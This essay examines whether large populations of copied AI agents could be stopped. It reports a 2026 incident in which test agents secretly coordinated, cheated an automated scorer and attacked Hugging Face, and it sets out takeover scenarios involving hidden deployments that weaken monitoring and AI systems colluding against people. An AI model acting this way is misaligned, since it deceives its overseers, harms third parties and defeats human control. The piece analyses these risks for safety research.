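# Can large numbers of copied AI agents pursuing one objective be stopped, and what decides it?

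## Copied agents, shared objectives and what it means to stop them

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Whoever holds the model can run as many agents as the available machines allow, all with the same abilities and much the same dispositions. A human organisation with as many members would need years of hiring, and its members' doubts and rivalries would slow it down or split it. Some researchers fear that a large population of copied agents with one objective would not have these limits, and that people, institutions and other AI systems could not stop it. Others think the copies would be fairly easy to stop because they depend on hardware, money and human owners.

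In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing, and meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

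### Weights, copies and the cost of running them

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts until the model performs well. Training uses a great many specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a file. If a model has a trillion weights at one byte each, the file takes up a terabyte, about the capacity of an ordinary external drive. Copying it costs almost nothing, and the copy can do everything the original could as soon as it runs. Human skill can't be copied this way, so a second surgeon takes as long to train as the first.

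A copy is one running instance of a model. Copies share the same weights but little else. Each has its own task, its own history of what it has read and done, and any notes its tools let it keep. Two copies started an hour apart may have different information and give different answers to a simple factual question. A group of chips can load the weights once and run many copies side by side with separate histories, so a thousand agents may depend on a few racks of hardware.

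Every copy of an agent uses chips, memory and electricity for as long as it works. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that if training a model takes vastly more computation than running it, the machines that trained it can afterwards run an enormous number of copies. Running them still costs money. Yegge (2026), a software engineer, described in *Fences, not Sandboxes* 50 to 60 agents that are building a video game and use about $122,000 of model time a month at list price, or more than $2,000 an agent. Yegge pays only about $5,000 a month because of discounted subscriptions. The agents' own programs run on one second-hand desktop computer, but the Claude models that direct them run on servers controlled by their developer, Anthropic. Anthropic could therefore stop much of the agents' work by closing 21 accounts.

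Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reported that Anthropic's engineers reached the limits of a single shared machine at about 100 agents, when more than half of the runs exhausted its memory, disk or processors. For a run with 1,000 agents, the engineers gave each agent its own small virtual machine, which held only that agent's files and tools. Every request to the model passed through a gateway outside these machines, so an operator could have halted all 1,000 agents at once by closing the gateway.

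### What agents can do in late 2026

Large teams of agents are now a commercial product. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documents a feature of its coding tool in which named agents split up a task, coordinate on a shared message board and submit their work to a checking agent. Anthropic's 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, took 28.7 hours to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A researcher and a few dozen agents had earlier needed 11 days for the same theorem, but the larger team started with 47 intermediate results from that work. Davenport (2026) noted with alarm in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that OpenAI has put about 10,000 agents on a single problem. Davenport would outlaw large swarms, arguing that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. That number is a guess, though nobody could read everything a thousand agents write in a day.

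The usual yardstick for single agents is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take a human expert. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert ten hours, though the agent itself may finish much faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, on METR's original chart, the length of task that the best models could finish doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

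METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

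It is also unclear how far these numbers apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own tests of judgment partly support this doubt. Its staff found no useful evaluations among those that models designed for them, according to Newsroom America, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

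So the copies are very strong at tasks where success is quick to check and noticeably weaker at others. Breaking into a computer system seems quick to check, since an attempt either gains access or fails. Arguments that rely on copies planning a campaign that takes months to show whether it is working therefore warrant more doubt than arguments about intrusion.

### Three routes to a shared objective

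The simplest way for copies to share an objective is for someone to give them all the same instruction, or to give it to a lead agent that divides the work, as in the Fermat run. The objective is then in the instructions, not the weights, so anyone who can change the instructions can change the objective, as long as the copies still obey.

Training can also leave a goal in the weights. Every copy then has it, even one that has never exchanged a message with the others, so no copy needs to recruit another. Karnofsky assumes something like this in his essay and considers only what would happen next. OpenAI found something narrower in its own model. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traced rising rates of elaborate cheating, and of unauthorised messages between agents, over a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. These habits are far from a plan to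 seize power, but thousands of copies share any habit that is in the weights.

The remaining route needs no common order or goal, because agents with quite different tasks can find the same means useful. Money, access to computers and freedom from interruption help with almost anything. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence. The Hugging Face attack is the clearest real example so far. Each agent had its own exercise, breaking into a particular piece of test software, and many of the exercises were probably impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed on their message board. An agent with an impossible exercise could pass only by deceiving the automated scorer, and a general method of doing that would help every agent in the same position. METR describes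 this as the agents' common objective, though nobody had given it to them.

Agents can converge in this way without sharing weights, since agents running a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. This convergence may be easier to undo than a goal in the weights. Withdrawing the impossible exercises would remove most of the reason to cooperate, whereas a trained goal would come back with every new copy.

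### "My task should succeed" and "this outcome should happen"

Copies with identical weights can still compete with each other. Suppose that training leaves every copy with the aim "my task should succeed". "My task" refers to a different task in each copy, so if two copies need the same server, each has a reason to take it from the other. An aim of the form "this outcome should happen" doesn't refer to any particular copy. It gives a copy reason to hand over the server, or to accept its own shutdown, whenever another copy can do more for the outcome. Philosophers call the first kind of aim agent-relative and the second agent-neutral.

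This difference matters a lot to anyone trying to stop a population of copies. Defenders could turn copies with agent-relative aims against each other, perhaps by offering one copy success at its own task in return for information about the rest. The same offer gives no incentive to a copy that cares only about an outcome the defenders want to prevent.

Today's agents get in each other's way when they work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four settings in which several simulated users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some teams stalled as they grew. The cause was probably confusion as well as rivalry, because naming a leader and clearly stating priorities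 improved results when the agents shared a budget. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle with peers that have their own goals.

An agent's aim can also shift while it works. Some of the Hugging Face agents risked failing their own exercise to run experiments that the group could learn from, although some of them believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway and so had little to lose.

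### What stopping can mean

"Could we stop them?" covers at least six different acts, and OpenAI's response to the July attack included most of them.

- Ending the processes in which copies run. OpenAI began to do this when it halted the evaluation runs that the agents belonged to. It is quick, and it undoes nothing that the copies have already done.
- Revoking access, meaning the passwords, keys and accounts that the copies use. A copy without them still runs but can reach less. OpenAI revoked credentials that its agents held.
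- Cutting off compute, by switching off chips or closing an account with a cloud provider. This halts every copy on those machines, including copies that nobody has noticed, along with all the legitimate work there.
- Securing the weights, so that neither a person nor an agent can start copies somewhere else. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model that had driven the attack.
- Repairing what the copies changed. OpenAI rebuilt an internal software service that the agents had misused, and any organisation in that position also has to look for stolen credentials that still work.
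- Preventing a restart. Here the obstacle is a human decision, and OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve starting it again.

An off switch, meaning any way for an authorised person to halt copies, covers ending processes and cutting compute. The other acts determine whether the halt lasts. OpenAI learned this in early July, when it removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the software service and restarted its tests, and agents soon set up a new message board on the rebuilt service. Each step had worked as intended, but OpenAI's staff did not yet understand what the agents had been doing, and they let the same kind of agent back into much the same environment.

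### Three situations

Which of these acts is possible depends on where the copies run and whom they obey.

Copies may be running on their developer's machines. If they run without the developer's knowledge or permission, researchers call this a rogue deployment. The developer has the weights and the chips and can shut the copies down, so the hard parts are noticing them and deciding whether to stop them. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also ran on their developer's machines, although they sent commands to other companies' servers. OpenAI still controlled the runs that produced those commands, and ending the runs ended the agents.

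Copies may instead be running on machines that their developer does not control. If they keep spreading, researchers call it rogue replication. This can happen only if the weights have left the developer or the model is open-weight, so that anyone can download it. In either case, it is too late to secure the weights. The copies also need chips and a way to pay for them. No single person can halt them all. Stopping them depends largely on how the removal rate, the share of running copies that defenders shut down in a given time, compares with the rate at which copies start new ones. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky grants that the threat of being unplugged would hinder hostile copies, but he takes little comfort from this because he expects a large population to find servers safe from shutdown, for example by recruiting people to rent them.

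In the third situation, the copies obey a human commander, who might be a head of government, a company's chief executive or a criminal with an open-weight model. The off switches may all work, but the commander does not want to use them. Stopping the copies then means stopping the commander, or persuading whoever supplies the chips and electricity to withhold them. Training copies to be more obedient would help when they act against their developer's wishes, but it does not help here and could make matters worse, because a copy that might otherwise have refused an order would carry it out.

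## The case that a population of copies could not be stopped

In a 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says he thinks that if AI systems turned on people and coordinated with each other, they would need only ordinary human ability to defeat humanity, because there could be so many of them. By defeat, he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had worried about a superintelligent system that could invent weapons or manipulate people far better than any human.

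The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A company trains an AI that can do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Karnofsky supposes that this happens around 2036.
2. On the machines that trained it, the company can run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.
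3. The copies earn money, which buys more hardware, and they find ways to run more copies on each chip. Their number could reach billions.
4. Some of them gain a site where people cannot switch them off, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". On paper it might belong to a human ally, so the authorities would have no obvious reason to look inside.
5. The headquarters builds up money, weapons and human supporters until governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Copies elsewhere then join in, and people lose the AI systems they were counting on for help.

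Karnofsky concedes that the copies would be vulnerable before they had a headquarters. Most of their servers would be in a few places, which people could attack or shut down if everyone knew the copies were hostile. So the copies would have to behave well until they were ready, much as a discontented population doesn't revolt until it sees a real chance of success. Karnofsky expects some AIs to cause trouble early but doubts that this would make the world give up AI. The July 2026 attack fits that expectation so far, since companies still run agents in large numbers.

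Rival companies or governments would each have AIs to use against the others. Karnofsky argues that this rivalry would offer no protection if the AIs on all sides were willing to work together against people. That is a large assumption, and the essay offers little support for it beyond the remark that AIs would have many ways to communicate, such as email.

### How many copies a training run pays for

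The figure of several hundred million comes from two numbers in a footnote. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. He adapted both from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, who used the human brain and other biological comparisons to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, so the computation used for training could instead run about 300 million copies for a year.

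Language models allow a more direct calculation. They read and write in tokens, which are pieces of words, about three quarters of a word on average. Suppose a model has N weights and learns from D tokens of text. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, and running takes about two:

- Cost of training = 6 × N × D
- Cost of generating one token = 2 × N
- Tokens that the training budget would pay for = 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

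The size of the model cancels out, so only the amount of training text matters. If a model is trained on 15 trillion tokens, a realistic figure for a large model, the compute used to train it could generate 45 trillion tokens of output. A copy that writes ten tokens a second, day and night, produces about 316 million a year, so the same compute could run about 143,000 copies for a year. That is about 1/2,200 of Karnofsky's figure.

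This difference comes entirely from his assumptions about training. At ten tokens a second, 10¹⁴ operations a second would run a model with 5 trillion weights. To spend 10³⁰ operations training that model, a company would need about 33 quadrillion tokens, or 2,200 times 15 trillion. *Counting AGIs*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong of how many copies of a human-level AI could run at once, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The training run Karnofsky assumes would be nearly 50,000 times as large. It would also be five times as large as the largest run that the research group Epoch AI thought possible before 2030.

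Karnofsky's training run also uses an unusually large number of tokens per weight. *Counting AGIs* cites a common rule for getting the most out of a training budget, which is to use about 20 tokens per weight. A developer who followed this rule with 10³⁰ operations would build a far larger model. Each copy would take more computation to run, so the budget would cover about 17 million copy-years. The size of the run therefore accounts for a factor of about 120, and the way Karnofsky divides it between weights and tokens accounts for a factor of about 18.

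Developers have moved closer to his assumption, though. They often train a smaller model on much more text than the rule recommends, because it is cheaper to run. They also spend a lot of computation on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and this does not make the model larger. Both practices raise the number of copies that could be run on a training budget, so 143,000 is probably low for current models.

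The chips are still there after training ends, but counting in copy-years also assumes that the developer can spend the budget only once. If training took 100 days, the same chips could run about 520,000 copies at once for as long as someone paid for the electricity. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used this method to get a similar figure of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at ten tokens a second. The real numbers would be somewhat lower, because a running model spends much of its time waiting for data from memory and so uses the chips less fully than training does.

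### What existing chips could run

Ten tokens a second is a little faster than people think in words, but an agent may need many more words than a person to do the same work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, noted that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. Producing that many tokens at ten a second takes between 3 and 28 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, the 45 trillion tokens calculated above would equal between about 22,000 and 225,000 years of human work. The number of copies, 143,000, falls within this range mainly because they work through nights and weekends, which offsets the extra tokens they use.

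The adjustment could be far larger for other kinds of work. *Counting AGIs* considers a model that needs 1,000 tokens for every one a person would need, which reduces the 143,000 to 143. On tasks that a model can't do however long it thinks, adding copies of the same model may not help.

The chips that run 143,000 copies at ten tokens a second could instead run about 14,000 at a hundred. The smaller population would do the same amount of work but react ten times as fast, which could matter more to defenders than the number of copies.

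Newer clusters change the count much more than any of this, because a company can run its model on more chips than it used for training. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute OpenAI uses to serve users could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. That equals the work of 80 million people if divided by the number of tokens a person thinks in eight hours, or between 2.4 and 24 million if divided by the number GPT-5 needed for eight hours' worth of software tasks. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available compute by the estimated computing power of a brain, gives about 100,000.

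Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) made a similar estimate for the whole world. It counted only Nvidia's newest generation of chips, about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and assumed they all ran one large open-weight model. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second on short requests, but only 500 million when each request contained 128,000 tokens of earlier material, as an agent's often does late in a long task. With a minimum of 35 tokens a second for each user, they could have run at most about 570 million copies with short histories or 14 million with long ones. Epoch AI found that this capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, which would raise the lower figure to nearly 50 million by the end of 2026.

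Which chips to count depends on the scenario. OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* argued that if weights leaked or copies escaped, most of the world's chips could soon be running them, so the count should not be limited to one company's cluster. One of the post's authors replied that long contracts would tie up some of that compute and that it is unclear how quickly anyone could obtain the rest.

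Karnofsky's several hundred million copies are far more than the computers used for one current training run could support, but the world's chips could run that many on optimistic estimates. These estimates are for models from 2025 and 2026. A model as capable as the one in his argument might be larger or require longer reasoning, and either would reduce the number of copies.

On the same figures, his second and fourth steps seem to conflict. OpenAI's whole fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If chips of that kind supported 7 million digital workers in the way Epoch AI estimated, each worker needed very roughly 75 watts. A hidden site with 100,000 of them would draw about 8 megawatts, as much as a modest data centre that a front company could plausibly rent. A hundred million would draw about 8 gigawatts, four times as much as all of OpenAI's machines, and nobody could hide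 that. More efficient chips and models will change these numbers, but for now a very large population would have to operate openly as somebody's legitimate business.

### Whether the numbers matter

Running costs are an obvious objection to Karnofsky's third step, in which the population pays for its own growth. Yegge's agents have a list price of more than $2,000 a month each, so a million would cost over $2 billion a month. The usual reply is that the agents could earn this back. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 did an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. Copies that found customers at close to human rates would therefore make a large profit.

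It is less clear that the copies could keep spending their profit on more chips. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing by a factor of about ten a year, roughly three times as fast as supply, so hostile copies would have to bid against many other customers to rent servers.

High costs per task also mean that the first human-level AI could be a few slow, expensive thinkers rather than a crowd of copies. Karnofsky partly anticipates this in a footnote, where he says that a company might run fewer copies of a larger model and that their total output is what matters. That reply is fair for research or earning money, but less convincing for tasks that need many separate actors at once, such as dealing with thousands of human allies.

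A different objection is that the argument depends little on the initial number of copies. Karnofsky considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs, and he thinks it may be more dangerous, because so much compute would be idle that one escaped AI could make a few copies, recruit some people, earn money and multiply. If that could happen, the danger doesn't require hundreds of millions of copies at the start. But if defenders would find the escaped copies and shut them down, hundreds of millions of copies on a company's own servers are not obviously harder to stop, since the company can switch those off too.

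This objection seems mostly right about how a takeover would begin. Whether copies can escape their owners depends on computer security and on who is watching. Numbers matter more later, when the copies have to outproduce the people opposing them. Even then, some tasks, such as building a factory or testing a weapon, take time however many copies work on them.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues from ability and speed as well as numbers. He describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of an AI model, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects computing clusters to be large enough to run them by about 2027. He compares them to 50 million such people appearing somewhere in the world, who he thinks would have "a fairly good shot" at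 taking over the world if they chose to.

Amodei's country is much stronger than Karnofsky's population, so someone could accept Amodei's conclusion and still doubt that human-level ability is enough. Amodei is also less sure about motive. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that models single-mindedly pursue one coherent goal. His concern rests on the weaker claim that models develop many strange behaviours, some of which may turn out to be both persistent and destructive.

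### Cotra's path through the AI company

In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a route to takeover that needs no headquarters on the outside. Cotra had helped to investigate the July incident and was alarmed by how many agents had cooperated, and for how long. The path starts with a rogue deployment inside an AI company, and most of it is still a forecast:

1. Agents keep a hidden deployment running inside the company. Nobody has observed this. The agents in July cooperated without permission and tried to falsify records of their own work, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from staff. Cotra expects agents to be capable of a lasting hidden deployment within six months, or by about February 2027.
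2. The hidden agents weaken the company's security and monitoring so that they can operate more freely. This is a forecast.
3. They bring newer and more capable models into the group and try to make those models serve its interests. This is also a forecast, although agents running two different OpenAI models did cooperate in July.
4. The company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the group controls how the company operates and how it develops later models. The handing over has begun: Amodei wrote in January that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code. Control by a hidden group is a forecast.
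5. Governments and militaries come to depend on the company's systems, and the group uses them to seize power by force. This is a forecast too.

The path avoids several difficulties in Karnofsky's argument. The company pays for the chips and electricity, so the copies do not have to earn money. A small group is enough to start with, because the company will keep building better models that the group can recruit. The off switches may work throughout, but they are no use if nobody knows there is anything to switch off. By the time somebody finds out, the company may be relying on the same systems to investigate.

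Cotra wrote that the July incident felt more than halfway from the known cases of AI cheating six months earlier to a full AI takeover. No scale exists for checking that judgment, but agents do seem to have become much more ambitious and cooperative in a short time. They were still trying to pass their exercises, though, and the path to takeover requires agents that want to keep a deployment going for months and make plans for models that don't exist yet. Cotra thinks another jump of the same size could provide that motive. The date in the first step is a forecast only of agents' abilities and doesn't cover when they might have the motive.

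The last step relies on Cotra's earlier argument, in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), that every country's military would eventually depend wholly on AI because nothing else could defend against other countries' AI-run forces. The AI systems on opposing sides might then cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. This step has drawn the most direct criticism of Cotra's path. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, takes the escapes and attacks seriously but argues that seizing military power is much harder than Cotra and others suppose.

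### When such a population could exist

In November 2026, forecasts of when AI will surpass human experts moved much closer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down by a substantial amount. By their definition, a company with this technology would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

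The first of these milestones is relevant to Cotra's fourth step. A company that prefers its AI researchers to any human team has little reason to keep people closely involved in building the next model. If a hidden group existed by then, it would be in a strong position.

In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the group also predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to use only 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together, they would do as much thinking as 50 million people at normal speed. During an hour-long meeting about whether to shut them down, each copy would have the equivalent of two days to think.

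Others expect danger even sooner. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Amodei wrote in September that AI could take over the entire internet in a similar period. Franzen himself is more worried about people using AI to harm other people.

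These forecasts are less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues relied most on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Christiano made his prediction in the same weeks, when many people were revising their views in response to METR's report. Lifland and colleagues take the estimate to mean that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Either AI has progressed faster than the people who follow it most closely expected, or the estimate is too high. METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between a factor of 1.3 and a factor of 3. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2, which would remove much of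 the reason for the new dates.

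## The case that humans could stop it

Even if the early forecasts are right and AI copies better than any human expert exist by the end of 2027, they would still run on machines that people own and repair. The copies might not all pursue the same objective, and the people trying to stop them would have AI too. Different writers have used each of these points to argue that humans could stop the copies, and each argument has a weakness.

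### Copies need supplies

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish what an AI system can do from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Power depends partly on the system's capabilities, but also on its access, such as an account with permission to spend money or an official who acts on its advice. A model that could run an electricity grid has no power over the grid until somebody connects it. They would therefore put more effort into controlling access than into perfecting a model's aims. They also expect organisations to test a system on small jobs before trusting it with important ones.

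Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. But they expect AI to spread slowly. In slides about the paper, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it, early adoption of those products, and the longer period in which people adapt to them. He also points to a big gap between models and products. If they are right, people have years to decide what AI systems may access.

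Copied AI agents need chips, electricity, cooling, someone to replace failed parts and someone to pay the bills. They need all of these at once, so defenders have to cut off only one. The defenders also don't have to be cleverer than the copies, since a technician can open a circuit breaker without understanding what the chips behind it are computing.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Katja Grace (2022), founder of the research group AI Impacts, compares a Stone Age genius, who might take all day to fetch water, with an average American today. The American has far more power because other people have built things and are willing to sell them. AI systems would also have to buy their share, but they usually own nothing and receive no wages, so the proceeds of their work go to their owners. Grace also notes that the Manhattan Project,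 which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with help from the mathematician John von Neumann, who was famous for his intelligence.

That comparison is a stronger argument against a lone genius than against a population of copies. The compute used for one large training run could run about 143,000 copies for a year, more than the Manhattan Project's workforce. Grace accepts that many AI systems together might achieve what one could not. But most of the project's workers built and operated plants. Copies would have to hire people or control robots to do that kind of work, and either would take time and leave evidence.

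The weakness of the argument is that supplies keep coming until somebody cuts them off. In Cotra's path to takeover, the AI company pays for the electricity throughout because it doesn't know that some of its copies are working against it. Copies can also take access nobody gave them, as the July agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

AI companies are not very cautious in how they use AI, either. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that this and three other items on Calvin's list were ordinary business. So access is spreading especially fast in the places where dangerous copies seem most likely to appear.

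People may also have less to withhold over time. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Another critical post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, notes that people moved to mental work when machines replaced physical labor, and asks what will be left once machines do mental work too. People would still own the power stations, but a boycott works only if nearly every supplier joins, because the copies need just one willing seller. Grace also sees a constant risk that persuasive AI systems would talk people into helping.

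The copies' dependence on human suppliers therefore protects people fairly well against copies that have to find their own hardware and money. It protects them much less against copies whose owner hasn't noticed anything wrong. The argument would fail completely if a population of copies ran for months on machines whose owners were trying to shut it out, while paying its own bills and getting broken parts replaced. A test in which copies only start up on new machines would not be enough to refute the argument, because staying there once suppliers object is harder.

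### Other systems need not take the copies' side

Karnofsky assumed that AI systems on all sides would be willing to work together against people. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued for years that whether they would is a design choice. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018) described advanced AI as a large set of different services, with agents as one product among many. Drexler later argued that people could safely get answers even from superintelligent systems they didn't trust, if they arranged the systems to prevent collusion, in which the systems jointly deceive their users.

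Drexler identifies six conditions that make collusion easier. Each has an opposite that makes it harder, and ordinary engineering practice often favours the opposite.

| Collusion is easier when | It is harder when | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many have to take part | Ask several systems for competing answers |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Add critics, any of which can raise the alarm |
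| The systems are alike | Their histories and aims differ | Give some the job of finding faults in others' work |
| Any system can message any other | Messages pass through a few channels | Connect only the parts that need each other's output |
| Decisions repeat and everyone sees the results | Each decision stands alone | Use fixed models that keep no memory of earlier problems |
| All the systems know these facts | They lack this knowledge | Give each one only the information its task requires |

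The first three rows matter most when they all hold. Suppose that each system has a 1% chance of exposing a plot, that one exposure is enough to ruin it, and that the systems decide independently. A plot then stays secret about 90% of the time among 10 systems, 37% of the time among 100, and only about once in 23,000 attempts among 1,000. But if the systems are copies that all make the same choice, the chance of secrecy is 99% whether there are 10 or 1,000, so large numbers help the defenders only if the systems really differ.

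Large numbers can also help the plotters. Dictators often keep their inner circles small because a larger circle can more easily gather enough members for a coup. A coup can succeed even if a few members refuse to join, whereas a deception that any single critic can expose requires every critic to go along with it. Drexler's method is therefore much better suited to checking whether an answer is honest than to preventing a subset of agents from seizing something by force.

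Grace argues that capable AI systems may have little motive to take over. A system can be good at making a supermarket chain profitable without looking for every possible way to do it. Customers for AI may prefer such systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Many aims are also short-term. Somebody who wants to win a timed game of chess has no use for a plan that takes a year to work. Even an ambitious aim gives little reason to take over the world if doing so is very difficult and there are easier ways to achieve the aim. In a world full of such systems, few would join a rebellion, even if they were highly capable.

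Grace adds that the standard argument for AI catastrophe would also apply to companies. They pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do far more than any individual, yet people keep them more or less under control. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a loss of control from ability alone. But companies consist of people, who can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and a population of copies may have no members who would do either.

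The usual answer to Drexler is that sufficiently intelligent systems would find a way round any such arrangement. If twenty systems far cleverer than people could all get more of what they want by cooperating, they would have good reason to look for a way, and the people who set up their incentives might not foresee what they found. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), drawing on another of Drexler's papers, suggests that AI systems might cooperate more easily than people because they could exchange parts of their internal representations directly, whereas people have to reduce a messy concept to a word.

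A second objection is that dividing AI into parts cannot remove the danger. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that either the parts would lack whatever makes intelligence powerful or one part would have enough of it to be dangerous on its own. Drexler responds that this confuses his older picture of AI services with his argument about collusion, which doesn't limit how intelligent each part can be. His answer seems fair, but the designer still has a hard job, because the arrangement has to hold against parts that are trying to defeat it.

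Drexler argues that some arrangements prevent collusion, which is enough to refute the claim that collusion is inevitable, but he does not show that companies will choose those arrangements. His systems answer questions, whereas the agents that companies now sell carry out long tasks and communicate over the internet, which accounts for much of their value. The July agents also showed that an attempt to keep systems apart can fail.

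Copies are the hardest case for him. He advises treating several copies as a single source of information, so a second copy's approval of the first one's answer adds little. He still sees ways to limit them. Copies without access to a shared clock would struggle to time a joint move. An auditor could also restart a saved copy repeatedly with different inputs, which would make deception riskier for the copy. These measures work only while people control the machines.

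The division argument therefore gives better reason to doubt that other AI systems would join the copies than to expect the copies themselves to split. Drexler would expect near-identical agents with a shared message board to cooperate, so their cooperation is weak evidence against the argument. It would be seriously weakened if systems from different developers, with opposed tasks and rewards for exposing one another, repeatedly covered for one another even though this made them do worse at their own tasks. Grace's version can be tested by checking whether agents with small, short-term aims start to accumulate money or access that their tasks do not require. The July attack is some evidence against it, because the agents were only trying to pass their exercises and still attacked another company.

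### Defenders would have AI too

Even if the copies did act together, they would share the world with many AI systems that work for other people. *Welcome New Players*, a chapter from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, describes civilisation as a superintelligence because it coordinates the intelligence of its many members. The chapter favours building on civilisation over creating a single dominant AI, even one with good values. In a world of many AI systems, hostile copies would be newcomers among many powerful groups with reason to protect what they own.

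Grace argues that AI agents' ability might matter less than people expect, because the agents should be compared with people who have the best available tools, and those tools improve along with the agents. An agent that made pictures in late 2022 would have been far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 who used an image generator. In contests between two sides, both might use AI, so the results might change little, as when brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers.

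Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to computer security. Programs that automatically search for software flaws could in principle have favoured attackers, but software makers can run them before release and fix what they find.

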